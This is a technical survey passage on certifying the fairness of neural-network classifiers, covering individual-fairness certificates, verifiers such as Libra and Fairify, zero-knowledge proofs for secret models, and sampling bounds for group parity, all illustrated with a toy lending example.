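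Few researchers have tried to correct this in certified defences. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, describe the fairness of certified robustness as largely unexplored. During training, they penalise the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. They link this eigenvalue to the worst class's error, and report better certified robustness for that class on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The eigenvalue is an imperfect proxy for that error because, with two classes, it is zero even if the classifier mistakes 40% of cats for dogs, as long as it never mistakes a dog for a cat.

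*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared classes across 22 defended networks from RobustBench. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and "automobile" was the strongest in ten. Since these networks were trained with different methods, the weakness of "cat" probably comes more from the images than from any one defence. Networks with higher overall scores also tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. This may be partly arithmetic, because doubling every class's score would double the gap.

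The scores that Shah and colleagues call certified don't prove robustness. The score for a correctly classified image is about 1.25 times the network's confidence margin, which is the probability of the right class minus that of the runner-up. They present this as an ℓ2 distance within which the prediction can't change. But the margin depends on a temperature setting, which rescales the network's outputs before they become probabilities. A low enough temperature pushes the margin close to 1 without changing any prediction, so every correctly classified image would get a score of about 1.25, even in a network with no defence. The scores are better evidence of which classes are hard for a network than of how much an attacker would have to change an image to alter the prediction.

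## Certifying the treatment of one person

To prove that a model treats one applicant consistently, a verifier has to show that everyone similar to her would get the same decision. If S(x) is the set of people similar to x, the claim about a model M is

$$\text{for all } x' \in S(x): \quad M(x') = M(x).$$

Certifying the treatment of one person is a local robustness problem in which a set of similar people replaces the ball around the input, so the methods for proving robustness need few changes.

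The lender approves a loan when b + 0.05g is at least 0.5, where b is the applicant's base score and g encodes their group. Two applicants are similar if their base scores differ by at most 0.02, whatever their groups. For an applicant with b = 0.6, the scores of similar people run from 0.58 to 0.67, so all of them get the loan. For an applicant with b = 0.47, they run from 0.45 to 0.54, so some similar people would get the loan and others would not, and no certificate exists.

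### Similarity as a logical rule

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) divides the work among three parties. A regulator defines similarity. A data producer turns each person's record into a short list of numbers, which we call a code. A data consumer trains a classifier on the codes without needing the original records or the definition of similarity. For instance, one team in a company could produce codes for several other teams that build models from the same customer data.

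The regulator writes similarity as a logical formula. One example is

$$\phi(x, x') = \bigwedge_{i \in \text{categories except race}} (x_i = x'_i)\ \wedge \bigwedge_{j \in \text{numbers}} |x_j - x'_j| \le \alpha,$$

which means that two people are similar if they match on every category except race and differ by at most α on every number. Formulas can also contain "or". In one rule, two people younger than 37 are similar if their ages are within 2.63 years, and two people older than 37 if their ages are within 5.26 years. Another rule compares law students by their rank within their own racial group, so two students can be similar even if their grades are far apart.

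The method then has four steps:

1. The producer trains an encoder f to give similar people nearby codes, at most δ apart in the ℓ∞ norm. As in adversarial training, PGD searches for a similar person whose code is too far away, and training corrects the encoder. A second loss keeps the codes useful for prediction.
2. For each person x, the producer computes the code z = f(x) and the distance ε from z to the farthest code of any similar person.
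3. The consumer trains a classifier h on the codes, using adversarial training with radius δ.
4. The consumer tries to prove that h gives the same answer everywhere within ε of z.

Steps 2 and 4 use the exact mixed-integer encoding that Tjeng and colleagues used for robustness. Categories such as race become variables that must be 0 or 1. During training, the search may use fractions that add up to 1, such as 0.3 of one race and 0.7 of another, so that PGD can follow a gradient. These fractions don't describe a real person, but the final proof doesn't use them.

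### Why the two proofs compose

Step 2 proves that the code of every similar person lies in a box of radius ε around z. Step 4 proves that h gives the same answer throughout that box, so every similar person gets the same decision. The argument doesn't depend on successful training, because if the encoder puts some similar people far apart, ε is large and step 4 fails.

Splitting the proof in two loses some certificates. Suppose the code is the lender's score and h approves any code of at least 0.5. An applicant with b = 0.55 and g = 0 has the code 0.55, and similar people have codes from 0.53 to 0.62. The farthest code is 0.07 away, so the box runs from 0.48 to 0.62. The proof fails because the box includes codes below 0.5, which h refuses, even though every similar person would get the loan. If the encoder ignored g, the codes would run only from 0.53 to 0.57 and the proof would succeed.

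### Certified shares and their cost

Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. The table shows results for a rule that lets one or two chosen attributes, such as sex or race, vary freely and every numerical attribute vary by 0.3 standard deviations (about four years of age in the Adult data). The left figure in each pair is for the same kind of network trained without the fairness loss. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%.

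| Dataset and prediction | Certified | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 47.5% → 97.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% | 74.7% → 70.8% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 30.9% → 75.6% | 65.6% → 63.7% | 64.9% → 62.5% |
| Crime (violent crime in a community) | 6.2% → 63.3% | 84.4% → 81.5% | 84.4% → 81.7% |
| German (credit risk) | 68.0% → 95.5% | 76.0% → 70.0% | 69.2% → 49.8% |
| Health (ten-year mortality) | 24.7% → 97.3% | 80.7% → 80.7% | 77.2% → 76.5% |
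| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 11.6% → 28.9% | 84.4% → 84.5% | 76.1% → 75.5% |

On five of the six datasets, fairness training lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 points and balanced accuracy by at most 3.9 points. It failed on the German dataset, where always predicting the larger class, which makes up 71% of the test set, would have been more accurate than the trained model. The model's balanced accuracy of 49.8% means that it gave nearly everyone the same answer, which makes certificates easy to obtain. Ruoss and colleagues warn that too much weight on the fairness loss has this effect. They used a hundredth of that weight on the Law School data, and they attribute the low certified share there to this choice.

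When only categorical attributes may vary, the share of people certified reaches 100% on four datasets. But for sex in the Adult data, running the model twice per person, once for each recorded sex, would have been enough to check each result. A verifier is needed when ages or incomes can also vary, because the set of similar people is then infinite.

Certification took an average of 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person for encoders with at most one hidden layer of 20 units. With 200 hidden units, exact certification took 31.9 seconds per person and certified 92.6% of people. A linear relaxation took 1.13 seconds per person and certified 91.4%.

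### Smoothing under a weighted metric

Randomized smoothing avoids this dependence on network size. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, adapted it to metrics that give each feature its own weight, such as

$$D(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

The method adds Gaussian noise with variance 1/(2πwᵢ) to each feature i, runs the model on many noisy copies, and returns each class's share of the votes. For a yes-or-no decision, the shares for any two people x and x′ provably differ by at most D(x, x′).

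As in the smoothing theorem for robustness, the worst case is a flat boundary. The peak height of a bell curve is 1/(σ√(2π)), so moving the curve a distance t carries at most t/(σ√(2π)) of its area across a fixed boundary. With the chosen variance, this equals t√w, which is the weighted distance. A feature with a smaller weight gets more noise, and as the weight approaches zero, the noise overwhelms the feature.

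Suppose the lender ignores g and wants approval shares to differ by at most twice the difference in base scores. This requires w = 4, which makes σ about 0.20. Applicants with base scores of 0.499 and 0.501, who used to get opposite decisions, now get 49.8% and 50.2% of the votes.

The guarantee covers the vote shares but not a majority decision, which would again give these two applicants opposite answers.

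In one experiment, a network that recognised epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 82.2% for logistic regression. Gaussian smoothing lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2 points under two of the three metrics tested. But the published accuracies are based on majority decisions, which lack the fairness guarantee. Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge this and also report the average vote share of the right class, which is compatible with the guarantee.

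Sampling adds a small error. With 100,000 noisy copies per person, there is at most a 0.018% chance that the estimated shares for any given pair of people differ by over one percentage point more than permitted.

### When "similar" comes from an image generator

A photograph has no entry for skin tone or age, so a formula over its pixels can't describe two faces that differ only in skin tone. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) define similarity with Glow, a generative model that converts a picture into a code and the code back into exactly the same picture.

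They average the codes of pictures labelled "pale skin", subtract the average code of the other pictures, and call the difference a. Adding a multiple of a to a face's code and converting the result back gives a face with paler or darker skin. If z is the picture's code, the similar faces are those with codes on the line segment

$$S(x) = \{z + t\,a : |t| \le 1\}.$$

The proof has the same two parts as before, but both now use smoothing. Center smoothing adds noise along the segment and bounds how far apart a second network can place similar faces. Ordinary randomized smoothing then gives the radius within which the final classifier's answer can't change. If the radius is larger than the bound, the classifier gives all similar faces the same answer. The two parts have error probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, so the certificate holds with at least 98.9% confidence.

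The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the classifier had to tell whether a person was smiling. When only skin tone varied, training for fairness raised the certified share from 0.6% to 98.0% and lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, age and hair colour varied together, the certified share rose from 0.0% to 86.5%. An ordinary image classifier was right 90.9% of the time, so the whole method lowered accuracy by about five points. Most of that loss came from classifying Glow's codes instead of the pictures. Each certificate took up to six seconds to compute, and the results cover only 312 test images.

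The jump from 0.6% to 98.0% exaggerates the gain in fairness because, as with robustness, some of the improvement is in how easy the model is to certify. Peychev and colleagues also compared each picture's label with the labels at the two ends of its segment, which gives an upper bound on the share treated fairly. This bound was 78.4% without fairness training and 99.6% with it. The original model may therefore have treated as many as 78.4% of the faces consistently, even though almost none could be certified. The fairness-trained model's true share is between 98.0% and 99.6%, apart from a small sampling error.

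The results also depend on how the researchers compute the direction a. When they took it from a classifier trained to detect pale skin, 34.0% of faces had certificates without any fairness training, up from 0.6%, although the segment was nearly as long. The difference between two averages may include traits other than skin tone, since pale people in the collection may differ from the rest in hair colour or makeup.

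This kind of certificate compares a photograph only with pictures that Glow can generate from it. It almost never compares two real people, because a second person's photograph would almost certainly lie off the segment. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the segment can exclude faces that a human would consider similar, and that their certificates may not hold in the real world.

### A certificate from a bank with a secret model

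All these proofs require access to the model, but a bank may refuse to reveal its model to customers. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each customer a decision, a fairness certificate and evidence that the bank computed both correctly, while keeping the model's weights secret.

The certificate is an ℓ2 radius around the customer's non-sensitive features. Anyone whose non-sensitive features fall within it should get the same decision, whatever their sensitive features. To compute it, the system fixes the sensitive attribute at each possible value, finds a robustness radius over the other features, and reports the smallest radius. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and is linear within each. The search starts in the customer's region and moves outward, nearest side first, until it reaches a side where two classes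 tie. It uses a lower bound on each distance because proving the exact distance would take a lot of computation.

The algorithm in the paper does not check that the decision is the same for every value of g, which this claim requires. For the lender's applicant with b = 0.47, the cut-off is 0.03 away if g = 0 and 0.02 away if g = 1. The algorithm as written would take the smaller distance and certify a radius of 0.02, even though changing g alone reverses the decision. The missing check would be easy to add, and the released software may already include it.

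Two cryptographic tools keep the weights secret. Before using the model, the bank publishes a commitment, a string that ties the bank to one set of weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the customer that the committed weights produce this decision and this radius. The proof reveals almost nothing else about the model, though the customer does learn how many sides the search crossed. A bank that made decisions with one model and certificates with another couldn't produce valid proofs.

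On a German credit dataset, creating a certificate took about 1.17 minutes on average on an ordinary processor. The certificate was 43.5 kilobytes, and customers can check one in seconds. But the networks had only two hidden layers, with at most ten hidden units in total. Yadav and colleagues say the system may be impractical for very large models, and suggest certifying only their last layers.

The customer still has to trust several things. Yadav and colleagues assume that the bank commits properly to a model before deployment, but they did not implement this step. Someone also has to ensure that every customer sees the same commitment, since otherwise the bank could commit to different models for different people. The proof doesn't show that the bank acts on the model's output, or that the distance is a sensible measure of similarity.

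The radius is hard to interpret. A small radius may mean only that someone is close to the cut-off. If the lender ignores g, an applicant with b = 0.51 gets a radius of 0.01 and one with b = 0.9 gets 0.4, although neither faces any bias. Yadav and colleagues found larger radii for the networks they considered fairer. But they had made those networks fairer with weight decay, a standard way to make a network's output vary more smoothly, and smoothness alone could explain the larger radii.

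### The next applicant

In the Adult test set, 97.6% of the 15,060 people were certified. Each certificate is a proof about one person and the people similar to them. For new people from the same population, 97.6% is only a statistical estimate, accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point. Around one in forty of them would have no certificate, and the only way to find out who is to run the verifier on each person. As with robustness certificates, uncertified people may be more common in one group than another.

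A company can instead certify each person when they apply, as is done for robustness. This would add about a second or less per person with the small networks that Ruoss and colleagues tested. The certificate remains valid even if the population changes, because it depends only on the model, the similarity rule and that person's record. But a company that wants to promise fair treatment before anyone applies needs a proof that covers every possible applicant.

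## Certifying that all similar people are treated alike

To prove a guarantee for every possible applicant, the verifier has to search all pairs of people for two who are similar but get different decisions, because there is no fixed person to start from. As before, h is the decision, and two people are similar if no feature differs by more than its tolerance.

Most verifiers accept one network and one input, so Khedr and Shoukry join two copies of the network into a single larger one that an ordinary verifier can accept.

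### Two copies side by side

The joined network, called a product network, takes the first person's features followed by the second person's. If a layer of the original network has weights W and biases c, the matching layer of the product network has

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W \end{bmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{bmatrix} c \\ c \end{bmatrix}.$$

The zeros prevent the two copies from affecting each other, so each computes exactly what the original network would. A last layer outputs |h(x) − h(x′)|, which is 0 if the decisions agree and 1 if they differ. ReLU units can compute this because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0). The verifier then searches for a pair within the tolerances that gives an output above zero. If no such pair exists, the network makes the same decision for any two people who are similar within those tolerances.

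For the lender that approves a loan when b + 0.05g is at least 0.5, the product network has four inputs, b and g for one applicant and b′ and g′ for the other. If only the group may differ, the verifier might return b = b′ = 0.47, g = 0 and g′ = 1.

Certifying that all similar people are treated alike is much harder than checking one ball. Joining two copies of a network with 40 hidden units gives 80 units. If all are unstable, they have about 10²⁴ combinations of active and inactive, compared with 10¹² for 40. More of the units are also unstable, because few stay active or stay inactive over the whole range of ages and incomes, whereas many do within a small ball around one applicant.

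Simple bounds also do not use the fact that the two people are similar. The lender's score runs from 0 to 1.05, so interval arithmetic on each copy separately shows only that the two scores differ by at most 1.05. If similar applicants have base scores within 0.02 of each other, their scores actually differ by at most 0.07. A verifier finds this limit only if it keeps the difference as a formula, (b − b′) + 0.05(g − g′).

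### What a perfect score implies

A faster verifier can't certify a property that the network violates. If people who differ slightly on a continuous feature must get the same decision, the network can't use a cut-off on that feature, as in the lender example. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, point out that Khedr and Shoukry's property therefore allows the decision to differ only between people in different categories.

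Khedr and Shoukry divide the domain into partitions, one for each combination of categorical values, and report the share of partitions without a counterexample. They test dependency fairness, where the two people compared may differ only in the sensitive attribute, and a second property that also lets numerical features differ slightly. Their networks have two hidden layers of 20 units each, or 30 each for the German data. In each pair of figures below, the left one is for ordinary training and the right one is for training with a penalty for unfairness.

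| Dataset | Accuracy, first property | Partitions certified, first property | Accuracy, second property | Partitions certified, second property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% → 82.33% | 1.77% → 97.86% | 84.55% → 82.34% | 6.40% → 100% |
| German | 75.30% → 72.66% | 14.81% → 92.59% | 75.30% → 73.00% | 8.64% → 95.06% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% → 65.08% | 47.22% → 100% | 68.30% → 65.08% | 11.14% → 100% |
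| Law School | 87.60% → 84.90% | 34.16% → 70.10% | 87.60% → 79.92% | 6.87% → 51.87% |

The 100% for Adult under the second property is strange because of what it requires. If every numerical feature has a tolerance, the network's decisions cannot depend on age, hours worked or any other number, only on categories such as occupation. The network still reaches 82.34% accuracy, so the restriction reduces accuracy only slightly on this dataset. On Law School, accuracy fell by almost eight points, and the share of students with a positive prediction fell from 21.51% to 9.10%.

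The two properties must differ in more than their tolerance, perhaps in the choice of sensitive attribute. The ordinary Adult network does better on the second, which would be impossible if the second were only a stricter version of the first.

The penalty is an upper bound on how far apart two people's scores can be. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a network is fair if training brings this bound to zero. But their bound covers all pairs of people, similar or not, so at zero everyone would get the same score. In practice they give the penalty a small weight and rely on the verifier for the proof after training. On the German data, a weight of 0.01 gave the 95.06% in the table, while 0.05 gave 100% but lowered accuracy to 66.33%.

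They also tried a penalty that applies only near the training examples. On the Adult data with a tolerance of 0.03, the verifier found no counterexample near any training example, yet only 65.98% of partitions were free of counterexamples. With a tolerance of 0.05, 81.42% of training examples had no counterexample nearby, and 6.40% of partitions had none. Certificates for individual people can therefore all succeed while the network treats other possible people unfairly. How much this matters is less clear, because the partition figures count every combination of categories equally, including combinations that may describe nobody.

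### Dividing up the input space

Urban and colleagues avoid the boundary problem by proving dependency fairness, which compares only people who match exactly on every feature except the sensitive one. Their tool, Libra, finds the inputs that lead to each decision without building a product network, then checks whether changing the sensitive feature can move someone from one set of inputs to another.

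Working backwards from the decision is exact but slow, because each unstable unit doubles the number of cases. Libra therefore starts with a quick forward pass that cuts the input space into boxes. It never cuts along the sensitive feature, so each box contains every value of that feature. A box needs no further work if everyone in it gets the same decision. Otherwise Libra keeps cutting until at most U units in the box are unstable. If the box reaches a minimum width L first, Libra sets it aside as undecided.

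Their small example has four hidden units and two inputs, loan size (scaled from 0 to 1) and age. Age is the sensitive feature, U is 2 and L is 0.25.

1. Over the whole input space, all four units are unstable, so Libra cuts the loan range in half.
2. For loans from 0 to 0.5, only one unit is unstable, so this box is ready for the backward analysis.
3. Loans from 0.5 to 1 still leave too many unstable units, and Libra cuts this box in half as well.
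4. The box from 0.5 to 0.75 has two unstable units and is ready. The box from 0.75 to 1 has too many, but it has reached the minimum width, so it stays undecided.
5. Working backwards, Libra finds the combinations of loan and age that lead to approval and those that lead to refusal. It then drops age from both sets. Loan sizes from 0.54 to 0.75 appear in both, so for these loans age can decide the outcome.

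The network is thus provably fair on 54% of the input space and biased on 21%, with the remaining 25% undecided. More computing time would allow a larger U or a smaller L, which would shrink the undecided part. These percentages treat every input as equally likely, but an auditor can supply a more realistic distribution.

Urban and colleagues trained networks with 20 hidden units on a version of the German Credit data that they had made perfectly fair. They kept the largest group, copied each record once for every other value of the sensitive feature, and left the labels unchanged. The networks were still biased by age on a median of about 7% of the input space, almost all of it for loans above €1,000. When the researchers added bias against people aged 60 and over who asked for large loans, the median for those loans rose to 23.41%. The analysis covered the whole input space, usually within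 minutes, but even with the fastest settings, the slowest run for large loans took almost seven hours.

Covering the whole input space soon became too difficult as networks grew. On Adult, Libra covered 99.9% of it in an hour and a half for a network with 20 hidden units, 61.4% in over ten hours with 80 units, and 24.3% in nearly ten hours with 320 units. With 1,280 units, it ran out of time after 13 hours. The size of the group being analyzed mattered more than the size of the network. For single white people up to about 53 years old with blue-collar jobs in the private sector, Libra covered 99.9% of inputs for the largest network in seven minutes.

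Fairify, which Biswas and Rajan published in 2023, also divides the input space. It prunes the network within each part and passes what is left to a general-purpose logic solver. Pruning can be exact, since a unit that is inactive throughout a part outputs zero there and doesn't affect the decision. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, report that Fairify refuted dependency fairness for 19 of 25 networks from three prediction tasks, left six undecided and proved none fair. For one income predictor with 84.85% accuracy, it ran for 178 minutes on 21 of 16,000 parts, finding counterexamples in 15 and leaving six undecided. At that rate, all 16,000 would take about three months.

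One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a network is fair, so the 19 refutations don't show whether the bias affects most applicants or hardly any. FairQuant's percentage of provably fair inputs is more informative. The tool computes symbolic bounds for a region of inputs and refines them by splitting the region further. According to Zhang and Sun, some of the input space is still undecided after this.

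### Leaving room near the cut-off

Another way to handle the boundary is to drop the requirement that decisions match. Benussi and colleagues (2022) use mixed-integer programming to bound the largest difference in the model's output between any two similar people. For the lender with a tolerance of 0.02, the largest difference in score is 0.07. This guarantee covers only the score, so similar applicants on either side of the cut-off can still get opposite decisions.

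Zhang and Sun saw this limitation in practice when they trained networks with the method and changed only the age in each test record of the Adult data. The decision changed for 7.17% of records, compared with 3.20% for an ordinarily trained network. The method is also slow. Khedr and Shoukry report that it took nine hours to train a network with one layer of 100 units, while their own method took less than 20 minutes on larger networks.

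Athavale and colleagues keep the requirement that decisions match but exempt uncertain ones. A network's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. For a threshold κ, they require that

$$\text{for all similar } x, x': \quad \text{if } \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa, \text{ then } h(x) = h(x').$$

If the lender's confidence grew with distance from the cut-off, an applicant who scored 0.499 would be exempt, but one who scored 0.9 would not. Global robustness has the same form but uses a different rule for which inputs are similar.

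Confidence comes from the softmax function, which contains exponentials that most verifiers cannot handle. Athavale and colleagues replace it with 35 straight-line pieces and give two copies of the network to Marabou, an existing verifier. Their networks have up to 50 units. For German Credit, they proved fairness by gender and by age at κ = 0.5 in about ten seconds each. With two classes, the top class always has a probability of at least one half, so these proofs cover every decision except exact ties.

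The COMPAS network did much worse. For gender, counterexamples appeared at every confidence level. For ethnicity, the network is provably fair only for decisions with a confidence above 0.999, and that proof took almost three hours. Marabou's counterexample had a true confidence of 0.969. The question is open between 0.969 and 0.999 because the softmax approximation can be off by about 0.17 with the network's three classes.

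A proof that covers only decisions with more than 99.9% confidence may cover very few people, or nobody. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass without being fair or robust. Something similar seems to have happened in their robustness test on German Credit. They report that the network is robust for all input distances when its confidence is above 0.75, and that it has counterexamples below 0.7. If it is robust at every distance, any applicant with a confidence above 0.75 must get the same answer as everyone else. But the counterexamples show that the network gives both answers, so no applicant can have a confidence that high.

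A company could deliberately reduce the number of decisions that a confidence-based certificate covers by dividing all the scores by a large number before the softmax. This changes no decision, but in a two-class network it pushes every confidence towards one half, so fewer decisions exceed the certificate's threshold. The certificate is therefore informative only if it is reported with the share of real decisions above that threshold.

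### The results side by side

The methods prove different things, so the shares in this table are not a ranking.

| Method and data | Network | What the proof compares | Proved | Refuted or undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khedr and Shoukry, Adult | 40 hidden units, trained for fairness | Decisions of people who differ only in the sensitive attribute | 97.86% of partitions | 2.14% not certified | Training under 20 minutes |
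| Khedr and Shoukry, Adult | 40 hidden units, trained for fairness | The same, but numbers may also differ slightly | 100% of partitions | None | Training under 20 minutes |
| Urban and colleagues, German Credit | 20 hidden units | Decisions of people who differ only in age | About 93% of the input space | About 7% refuted | About 6 minutes (median) |
| Urban and colleagues, Adult | 320 hidden units | Decisions of people who differ only in gender | 24.3% of the input space | 75.7% undecided | 9 hours 42 minutes |
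| Fairify, three tasks | 25 networks | Decisions of people who differ only in the sensitive attribute | No networks | 19 refuted, 6 undecided | 178 minutes for 21 of 16,000 parts of one network |
| Benussi and colleagues | 100 hidden units | Scores of similar people | A limit on the difference | Does not apply | 9 hours of training |
| Athavale and colleagues, German Credit | Up to 50 units | Decisions with confidence above 0.5 | Whole domain, for gender and age | None | 10 to 11 seconds |
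| Athavale and colleagues, COMPAS | Up to 50 units | Confident decisions, by ethnicity | Confidence above 0.999 | Refuted below 0.969, undecided in between | 171 minutes |

Every network in the table is tiny by current standards, though many models for tabular data are small too. Urban and colleagues tried networks with up to 100 layers of 100 units each on their datasets and found no gain in accuracy.

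### Keeping a fair network fair

Because accurate networks are so hard to certify after training, Zhang and Sun start with a network that is already provably fair and try to keep it fair as it trains. Fair starting points are easy to find because a network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same answer. But such a network can hardly learn, so they use tiny random weights and check the result with Fairify. Fairify proved all six starting networks fair, taking between 2.3 and 38.1 minutes. These networks have 124 hidden units, so size alone cannot explain why Fairify proved none of the 25 trained networks fair.

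Training then hides the sensitive attribute behind a technique called randomised response. Each time the program uses a record, it keeps the true value with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\gamma}}{e^{\gamma} + k - 1},$$

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. With two groups and γ = 2, it keeps the true value 88% of the time. With γ = 0, the value is a coin toss. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the updates that could make the network depend on the attribute cancel out on average.

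They conclude that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair for every possible input, but their proof doesn't support this. The theorem covers a single update, while training takes thousands, and it shows only that the new network is "expected to be individually fair". It relies on an approximation that is accurate for very small updates, and it bounds the probability of a large deviation without ruling one out.

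A small deviation can break a property that must hold for everyone. Suppose the lender's score is b + wg, with g coded as −1 or 1, and w starts at zero. If the random values in a batch don't balance exactly, w might move to 0.001. Applicants with base scores from 0.499 up to 0.501 then get different answers depending on their group. Dependency fairness over the whole domain is now false, though a test on a few thousand real applicants could easily miss it.

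Zhang and Sun tested the trained networks this way, by changing the sensitive attribute in each test record. The decision never changed on any of the six datasets. They had used Fairify on the starting networks but did not run it on the trained ones, so the result is good empirical evidence of fairness on realistic inputs rather than a certificate.

Accuracy fell only slightly on most datasets. It dropped by less than 0.1 percentage points on Adult, from 83.30% to about 83.2%, and did not drop on Health. On COMPAS it fell from 72.53% to 67.75%. Training on Adult took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training and about a quarter of the time that the method of Ruoss and colleagues needed.

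Leaving the sensitive attribute out, as the lender did with g, is simpler and guarantees dependency fairness without a verifier. Khedr and Shoukry object that proxies remain, but the same objection applies to any certificate that compares only people whose other features match. Urban and colleagues argue more persuasively for keeping the attribute, since a lender may sometimes have a legitimate use for it, such as for large loans to people above a certain age. Zhang and Sun did not compare their method with networks trained without the attribute, so their results don't show that randomising it is better than removing it.

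### A standard way to ask about pairs

Verifiers in the annual VNN-COMP competition read problems in a shared format, VNN-LIB. Its first version supports only one network with one input and one output, so anyone comparing a network's outputs for two people had to merge two copies of the network into a single model file. That file did not record that the copies were identical, so the verifier could not use that fact. The merged file also differed from the one a company would run.

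*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of VNN-LIB that allows several networks in one query. An "equal-to" statement declares that two of them are the same model file. For the lender, the query would declare the network twice and require the base scores to match, the groups to differ, one output score to be at least 0.5 and the other to be below 0.5. If the verifier shows that no inputs meet all these conditions, it has proved dependency fairness.

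The "equal-to" statement also lets a verifier reuse results about one copy, such as the range of each unit, for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, but they give no measurements. Reusing ranges would save repeated work, but the verifier would still have to track how the two people's scores vary together, which is the main difficulty. The format also requires users to state whether a proof may assume exact arithmetic, so the query at least shows whether the proof ignores rounding errors.

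Roy and colleagues report that the teams behind several leading verifiers have committed to the new version, but don't name them. Problems in the new format were also planned for the 2026 competition. But a verifier can adopt VNN-LIB 2.0 without accepting queries that involve more than one network, so support for the format doesn't guarantee support for fairness checks. Khedr and Shoukry got their two-copy results above by adapting a general verifier, PeregriNN, themselves, and Athavale and colleagues did the same with Marabou. Libra, Fairify and FairQuant are separate tools built for fairness.

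## Certifying equal outcomes between groups

A verifier can prove dependency fairness from the network alone, but demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, also depends on who applies. The lender that ignores g approves 50% of one group and 37.5% of the other, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. If everyone in one group had a base score above the 0.5 cut-off and everyone in the other had one below it, the gap would be 100 points. Any model that approves some people and refuses others would have a 100-point gap in some population, so only a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies demographic parity for all populations.

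A guarantee about groups needs information about the population. Some researchers use a complete model of the population to calculate each group's approval rate. Others sample people and bound the gap between the groups' approval rates, with a small probability that the bound is wrong. Another method restricts what a classifier can learn about each person, which limits the gap for any classifier built under that restriction.

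### Calculating the rates from a population model

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, a tool that takes as input a program that makes decisions and a program that generates random applicants.

In one example, an employer uses a program that hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus their college's rank exceed −5. An applicant from the twelfth-ranked college needs more than seven years of experience. The program does not use ethnicity as an input, but in the population model, minority applicants' colleges rank five places lower on average. The question is whether the hiring rate for minority applicants is more than 90% of the rate for everyone else.

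FairSquare answers it as follows:

1. It turns both programs into one logical formula. The formula describes a region in the space of possible applicants, such as all minority applicants who get the job.
2. The probability of that region is its volume, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. The region's slanted edges make this hard to calculate, so FairSquare fills it with boxes that don't overlap and adds up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound.
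3. It fills the space outside the region in the same way, which gives an upper bound.
4. It keeps adding boxes until both bounds on the ratio of hiring rates fall on the same side of 90%.

FairSquare proved that the employer's rule fails the test. When the researchers made experience count five times as much, FairSquare proved that the new rule passes.

They then tested 13 small income predictors with three population models, using a threshold of 85%. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 cases, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. None of the decision trees uses an applicant's sex, yet several were fair under one population model and unfair under another. The simplest population model treats all features as independent, so a predictor that ignores sex passes automatically. Leaving aside two predictors that the researchers had adjusted in favour of women, FairSquare proved only three fair under all three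 population models, and these were the three least accurate, at 65% to 71%.

FairSquare's proof applies to the population model, which may not match the real applicants. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) proposes that a government agency publish a population model, perhaps based on census data, and that organisations test their programs against it. This would stop a company from choosing a population that makes its program look fair, but a particular lender's applicants may differ greatly from the country as a whole.

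The calculation is also slow. FairSquare ran out of time on networks with only two hidden units. A later method, in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), takes less than a minute on problems that FairSquare can't solve in 15 minutes.

### Counting instead of calculating

Sampling avoids the calculation. If an auditor draws n people at random from a group, Hoeffding's inequality puts the group's true approval rate within ε of the observed rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

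$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 people from each of two groups and wants 95% confidence overall. Each group gets half of the 5% error, so δ = 0.025 and ε is about 0.047. If the observed rates differ by 0.03, the auditor can certify only that the true gap is at most 0.03 + 2 × 0.047, or about 0.124, which is about four times the observed gap. With 100,000 people per group, ε falls to 0.0047 and the certified bound to about 0.039.

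The 95% confidence holds only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor who recalculates the bound after every person and stops at the first good result has many chances to be wrong. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) solves this problem with a tool called VeriFair, which draws people from a population model, runs the classifier on them, and uses a bound that holds at every sample size at once. VeriFair can therefore stop as soon as the bound shows whether the classifier is fair. However, its bound is wider. With 1,000 people per group and the same confidence, ε is 0.080 instead of 0.047.

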